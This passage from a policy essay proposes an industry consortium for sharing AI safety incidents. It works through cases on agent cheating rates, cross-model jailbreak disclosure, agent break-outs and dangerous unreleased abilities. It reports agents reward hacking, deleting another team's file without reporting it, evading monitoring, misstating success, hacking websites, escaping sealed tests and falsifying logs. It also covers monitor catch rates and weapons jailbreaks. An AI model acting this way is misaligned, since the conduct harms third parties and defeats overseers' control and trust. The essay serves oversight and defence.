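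Congress could therefore pass the part of the bill on exchanging information and debate the rest separately, but it has done neither. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported in September that senators had at one point secured a narrow exemption in the annual defense policy bill. But in mid-November the Chamber's experts were still debating whether there should be an exemption.

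Developers could start a modest exchange without waiting for Congress. They could write rules that exclude prices, costs, customer names and release plans, have a neutral body send the warnings, and admit any developer that meets the published conditions. They could then submit the rules to the Justice Department for a business review. A favorable letter would not stop a private lawsuit, but it would give company lawyers something better to rely on than withdrawn guidelines. If the department took a year to answer, or refused, the developers would have much better evidence that they need a new law.

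## Four cases put to the proposed arrangement

Legal permission to exchange records doesn't show that an exchange would be worth having. That is easier to judge by putting real problems through a specific design. The design below is only an illustration, assembled from parts that health researchers and drug companies already use:

| Part | What it carries | Who sees it | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
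| Alert desk | Warnings about jailbreaks and break-outs | Two named engineers at each affected company | Hours |
| Near-miss reports | Staff accounts of what nearly went wrong, and why | The custodian's analysts, who send members an edited lesson | Ten days to report, a week to edit |
| Federated counts | Totals of incidents, near misses and uneventful runs | The custodian, which sees only totals and publishes one a year | Every quarter |
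| Reading room | Transcripts, held in a secure facility | Researchers whom an independent committee approves, but no rival's engineers | Weeks |

A charity acts as neutral custodian and runs all four parts. Developers and the vendors that test their models can join. Outside assessors check a sample of each member's records on site. The design assumes that Congress has created a narrow privilege for near-miss reports and that antitrust enforcers have cleared the rules, neither of which has happened.

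### How often agents cheat

An agent cheats, or "reward hacks", when it fools the check on its work instead of doing the work. Gray Swan, a security startup, already publicly compares developers on cheating. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives cheating rates for 20 models, each averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gray Swan repeats every variant of a scenario five times. In one run, an agent had to free up space in file storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

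OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and its GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%, a difference that could easily be chance. Google's rates were 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon, 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Because rates can vary that much within one company, a customer would learn very little from a single figure for Google.

The consortium should not try to compare released models, because a federated count would be worse for this than Gray Swan's tests in almost every way. It would be slower, it would hide the companies' names, and each company would be assessing its own models. Gray Swan also keeps its test items private, so developers can't train on them.

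Gray Swan tests models on set tasks, but developers also need to know what agents do to real users. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe cases of agents evading monitoring and of agents misrepresenting their success, each in around 2% of sessions. The sessions came from a public dataset and from coding work at Transluce, the research group Zhang belongs to. Developers hold far more of these records, and a federated query could count cases of cheating in them without moving any customer's code.

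The companies would first have to make their counts comparable, because each uses a different automated monitor to find cheating. UK AISI, the British government's testing institute, treats its own cheating rates as lower bounds because its monitor misses some cases. NIST similarly describes its figures as detections by its current review tool. If the custodian knows how good each monitor is, it can correct for this in the way epidemiologists correct for imperfect medical tests:

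true rate = (share flagged − false alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false alarm rate)

Here are two invented developers:

| Developer | Sessions flagged | Cheats the monitor catches | Honest sessions it flags | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0% | 80% | 1.0% | 2.5% |
| B | 1.5% | 50% | 0.2% | 2.6% |

A's and B's agents cheat about equally often, although A's raw rate is twice B's. The custodian could measure the monitors' catch rates by running them all on the same set of transcripts, after people had labeled the cheats by hand. Even with 200 labeled cheats, B's estimated catch rate could be anywhere from 43% to 57%, which would put its corrected cheating rate between 2.3% and 3.0%. The cheats in the shared transcripts might also be easier or harder to catch than those in B's own.

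The main information leaked would be commercial, since the number of sessions shows how much customers use a product. Secure aggregation would hide that number from the custodian and rivals, but it would also hide each developer's rate. Each developer would therefore have to apply the correction itself and let an assessor check it. A quarterly total is frequent enough for this purpose.

### A jailbreak that works on several models

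Suppose an outside researcher finds wording that gets four companies' models to explain how to build a chemical weapon. Today the researcher would struggle to report it to all four companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026) that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from whatever programs they have for reporting security flaws. OpenAI and Anthropic accept reports about weapons only from researchers who have been accepted into a program and have signed a nondisclosure agreement. Those agreements don't clearly let a researcher tell a second company about the same jailbreak.

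In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI a jailbreak, with redacted evidence that a model had given clear steps for building a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for several developers, yet even its staff have had to rely on personal contacts to get attention. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) describes the same pattern, in which researchers report a flaw to one developer and overlook others whose models share it.

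In the illustrative design, the alert desk would handle the jailbreak alone:

| Time | Step | Who has the wording |
|---|---|---|
| Start | The researcher submits the jailbreak | Two staff on duty |
| 1 hour | They reproduce it and give it a provisional rating | The same two |
| 4 hours | They try it on every member's models | The same two |
| 6 hours | They phone each company whose model failed | Two engineers at each of those companies |
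| 2 days | The companies report whether they have blocked it | Nobody new |
| 30 days | All members get a description of the method | Nobody new |

The rating matters because engineers will stop answering the phone at night if most of the calls are trivial. Anthropic has drafted a scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks that runs from 0 to 4, with each level several times more serious than the one below. It adds up scores for how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily an attacker could find it. A jailbreak that only a trusted reporter knows scores zero on the last measure, so the desk would have to raise the rating if the wording leaked. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that in November the Frontier Model Forum proposed its own rating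 system, based on gains in capability, scope and ease of use.

The desk should rate the jailbreak separately for each model it works on, because wording that does little harm on a weak model could do a great deal on a strong one.

Building on existing channels would be simpler and would do most of this. The CERT Coordination Center, part of a software research institute, has passed reports of software flaws to all the affected companies since 1988. In July 2026, university researchers released FLARE-AI, a free tool that sends reports about AI systems to the center. The center could become the alert desk if it hired people who can judge models' answers about chemistry and biology, and if developers gave it standing access to test their models. The Forum's members can already exchange jailbreaks under their 2025 agreement.

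The easiest improvement would be a sentence in each nondisclosure agreement that lets researchers report a jailbreak to every company it affects. Anthropic already allows this for cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5. Companies should also rehearse how they would respond to an incident. The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked incident response plans third for cost-effectiveness, ahead of information sharing.

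### A break-out, before and after it does harm

The Hugging Face break-in had a longer history than OpenAI's account of May suggests. In *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) searched the public records of a service that scans web addresses for security threats. They found that AI agents had been using the service to get around limits on their internet access since at least March 6. That day, an agent trying to get Thai drug-enforcement statistics requested the data directly, then tried a service that turns web pages into text, and finally packed a small program into a web address.

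Between May 25 and June 21, agents went further and tried to hack three websites that had not given them the data they wanted. The targets were the University of New Mexico's digital library, a public data site called Data USA, and an Australian government health institute. The agents were looking up statistics, and none had a cybersecurity task. Cable and colleagues link the second and third attempts to a group of agents that OpenAI has confirmed were its own, and found no sign that any of the three attempts succeeded.

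At this stage, the arrangement would help mainly through near-miss reports. OpenAI's first known near miss inside its own network came on May 8. With ten days to report and a week to edit, other members would have received the report by May 25, the day agents began probing the New Mexico library. That is too late to prevent the first attacks, but almost seven weeks before agents got into Hugging Face. Members would have learned that an agent had tried to reach the internet through a package store and how to check for it, but not which model it was or what it had been working on.

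The custodian's analysts would also have to decide which near misses deserve attention, and those involving agents that communicate should rank high. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected a cheat, 34% of agents still cheated. A single agent looking for a way out is a fault to fix, but if it leaves a note telling other agents where to look, hundreds of attempts could follow.

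All of this depends on someone at OpenAI recognizing a near miss, which is the design's weakest point. The scanning service's records were public for months before anyone published an analysis of them. The custodian should therefore accept reports from outsiders, such as website owners who notice odd traffic. Other industries have benefited from this. Wei and Heim cite a study of collisions between aircraft and wildlife in which at least ten smaller systems added to the main reporting system's data.

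Testing vendors should report too. In late July Irregular told the affected developers about the breaches in its tests, according to Constantin, but the developers announced them at different times over seven weeks. If Irregular had belonged to the consortium, one report could have reached every member on the same day, including any that used a similar setup from another vendor.

Once agents had broken into Hugging Face, the alert desk would take over. It could start with a short message telling recipients that agents had left a sealed test through a package store, and asking them to check their own stores and look for stolen credentials. The desk would tell the store's maker about the flaw first and leave the method out of the message, because anyone else running the same software would still be exposed. The transcripts would go to the reading room over the following weeks. Researchers there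 would probably use AI models to read them, and Vaid's results suggest some caution. Of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. An AI that reads transcripts as evidence may behave differently, but the reading room should still start a fresh copy for each batch and keep the copies from communicating.

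OpenAI's public announcement of the incident was simpler than sharing through the consortium and nearly as good, since it was enough to start Anthropic's search. METR also publishes *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a collection that includes 18 cases from its tests of models that companies had shared with it. No agent in the collected cases took effective steps to disable monitoring or erase evidence. The collection evidently doesn't cover July, when some of OpenAI's agents were falsifying their logs, so it would need regular additions to stay useful as a warning. The consortium would help most in the weeks before an incident, when a company has nothing it feels obliged to announce.

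### A dangerous ability in an unreleased model

Suppose a developer finds that a model it hasn't released can reliably discover serious flaws in widely used software. Most of the illustrative design would be the wrong place for this information, because rivals would learn that such a model exists, which could speed up their own work. The people who most need to know are the makers of the software, who have to fix the flaws, and a government body that can judge the danger.

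The developer should therefore tell them directly, within days and before its own staff start using the model widely. An assessor inside the company could confirm the finding. The consortium's members would hear nothing about the model at this point. Later they could get a description of safeguards that worked. They could also get the test that revealed the ability, once experts had removed anything that would help someone misuse it.

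Finding out whether other models can do the same thing does require data from several companies. The answer can change an incident's rating on Anthropic's draft scale, which includes the example of a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in a common piece of software. This would have been serious in December 2021, assuming no other tool could find the flaw then, but it rates zero today because every scanner detects it.

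The custodian could send all six developers a sealed test and use secure aggregation to learn how many have a model that passes. Only the custodian and a government testing institute, such as UK AISI, should see the total, because seeing it could make a developer hurry. A developer whose model passed would know that it was alone in the lead if the total were one, or that three rivals had caught up if it were four.

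If the institute already tests unreleased models, it may not need the query. It could run the same test on each company's model itself and would know which company to call. That would be better than a masked count for a danger this serious, provided that every developer gives the institute access.

### The free-rider problem

The obvious objection is that developers wouldn't join, or would join but withhold their worst records. Sharing a record mostly helps other companies, while the company that shares it bears the legal risk and embarrassment. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that fear of liability is already one reason companies leave jailbreak reports unanswered. A busy or badly organized safety team could also leave reports unanswered, so the silence alone doesn't prove that companies fear liability.

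A small example shows the problem. Suppose a shared record is worth 3 points to a developer that reads it and costs 2 points to the developer that sends it. These are the results for developer A, depending on what developer B does:

| A's choice | B shares | B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| A shares | 1 | −2 |
| A withholds, and anyone may read the records | 3 | 0 |
| A withholds, and only contributors may read the records | 0 | 0 |

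If anyone may read the records, A does better by withholding, whether or not B shares. B faces the same choice, so both withhold and get nothing, although each would have gained a point if both had shared. Adding members doesn't remove the incentive to withhold. If six developers share one record each, everyone gets 5 × 3 − 2 = 13 points, but a developer that withheld its own would get 15.

If only contributors can read the incident data, A now prefers to share if B does. But if A expects B to withhold, A will withhold too, so the consortium could fail to start even though every developer would like it to exist. A contract that takes effect only when, say, four developers have signed would deal with this, because no developer would have to share before the others commit.

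The contributors-only rule still does little to get the worst records shared. Suppose A has a second record, of a serious break-out, and would lose 10 points by sharing it. A has already earned its access with the less damaging record, so it gains nothing by sending this one. It will do so only if the expected penalty for hiding it exceeds 10 points. If outsiders have a one-in-five chance of finding out, the penalty has to exceed 50 points, but if assessors read the logs and raise that chance to four in five, it only has to exceed 12.5. For companies this rich, better checking is probably more realistic than enormous fines.

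Developers that deal with each other for years might also share out of self-interest, since a rival could respond to withholding today by refusing to help next month. But this incentive depends on the rival noticing that they withheld something, and it has no way to see a near miss that nobody reports.

### What would make developers contribute

| Incentive | What it would bring in | Main weakness |
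|---|---|---|
| Law | A minimum report from every developer the law covers | Companies may write as little as the law allows |
| Money | Staff time to convert and check records | The largest developers don't need it |
| Access in return for data | Records from developers that want to read others' | A few harmless records may be enough to qualify |
| Customers and insurers | Attention from senior managers | Companies gain by reporting fewer incidents |

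Offering access is the best way to start, at least except for urgent warnings, because it costs little and drug companies have shown that rivals will accept it. Funding would help smaller members most, since the cost of converting reports is one reason so few patient safety organizations contribute to the American national database.

Pressure from customers could easily backfire if they judge developers by self-reported incidents, because a developer could win back a lost customer by reporting fewer. A bank that reads Gray Swan's tracker instead can choose a model that cheats less, and the developer that lost its business can win it back only by improving its model. Insurers would have the same problem as customers if they set prices by the number of reports. They should charge a developer less for passing an audit of its records, so that an honest company with many near misses pays less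 than one that claims to have none. Governments can use their buying power to require reporting directly. Wei and Heim note that White House memoranda in 2024 required federal contractors to report serious AI incidents to agencies.

None of these incentives replaces a law for the most damaging records. The law could be narrow, requiring large developers to report any attempt by an agent to leave a sealed test environment and letting assessors check the logs. The incentives would then encourage companies to supply the details that a short legal notice leaves out.

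### Developers outside the existing groups

A consortium of the Frontier Model Forum's six members would leave out companies whose models attackers can use just as easily. In July 2026 FAR.AI measured the cost of reliably jailbreaking four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted jailbreaking, while SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300. Google belongs to the Forum and SpaceXAI doesn't, so membership doesn't guarantee strong safeguards. But if members block a jailbreak and an outside company never hears about it, attackers will use that company's model.

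The alert desk should therefore warn any developer whose model fails, whether or not it has joined. A nonmember would get only the wording that broke its own model. This rewards free riders, but the fix helps the people a weapon would harm much more than it helps the company. SpaceXAI would still have a reason to join, because only contributors could use the near-miss lessons and the reading room.

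Smaller firms rarely have staff to convert records into a common format, and many build products on a larger developer's model. They could report through a web form and pay little or nothing. Their reports would be short but would cover a wide range of uses that the large developers don't see. The Open Secure AI Alliance, the coalition behind SAFE, would be an obvious place to recruit them.

Chinese developers are much harder to include. After the disputes over distillation, few Western developers would let a Chinese rival read their transcripts, and Chinese companies would probably be just as reluctant. Wei and Heim report that a Chinese regulation from 2023 already requires AI services to report illegal content to the government and to give users a way to report problems. In one plan, the Chinese government also endorsed sharing information about threats internationally, but it did not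 specify how this would work.

Even if no one in China joined the consortium, its alert desk could test jailbreaks on the many Chinese models that are free to download and tell the developers which jailbreaks worked. The consortium could also share general warnings, such as one about agents and package stores, because they contain nothing that the sender needs to keep from a rival country. Governments could pass these warnings to each other, much as they already do with some warnings about aircraft or disease.

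### Mandatory reporting to a government body

The main alternative to a consortium is a law requiring developers to report incidents to a government body, which would investigate and publish the lessons. This would avoid most of the antitrust problem. It would also avoid the free-rider problem, since SpaceXAI would have to report on the same terms as OpenAI. Small firms and the public would see the lessons without having to join a consortium.

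Experience in other industries supports a government role. Eight of the nine industries that Wei and Heim studied have official or other systems in addition to independent databases. Independent databases of AI incidents have had little industry support, and most of the leading contributors to the best-known one come from civil society. In the US, work on a federal system may have begun. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reported in October that a new government group, the Super Intelligence Force, had used its first meeting to order the creation of incident reporting mechanisms.

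The four cases would go quite differently under such a system:

| Case | Government body | Consortium |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating rates | Could require counts of real use from everyone | Gets counts only from members |
| Shared jailbreak | Has to pass on wording within hours, which few agencies are set up to do | Better, if developers give it access for testing |
| Break-out: near miss | Developers may report very little | Better, if the law protects the reports |
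| Break-out: incident | Better, because it can compel evidence and act for the victims | Depends on what the developer hands over |
| Dangerous ability | Better, because the information should go to few people | Mostly the wrong place |

A government body would have the most trouble getting companies to report near misses, especially if it could also punish them for what they report. Barton-Cooper and Gleave recount that an alleged jailbreak led the US government to shut down access to Claude Fable 5 within days of its launch. Whether or not that decision was justified, a company that has lost its newest product over one jailbreak will hesitate to report another.

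Governments can reduce the problem by keeping learning separate from punishment, as NASA does for pilots. The Federal Aviation Administration has at least eight voluntary reporting programs for different groups of workers, alongside its compulsory rules. Similarly, the law could require serious AI incidents and attempted break-outs to be reported to a government body, while a protected, voluntary channel would take other near misses. The consortium's charity could run that channel under contract, with the government paying for it and publishing the lessons.

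The companies seem open to something in between. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the US government to "mediate or at least enable" cooperation on safety, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount* (Yildirim, 2026). Mediation would be more useful than permission alone, because a government that only enabled the exchange would leave each developer free to stay out, and those with the most to hide would have the strongest reason to stay out.
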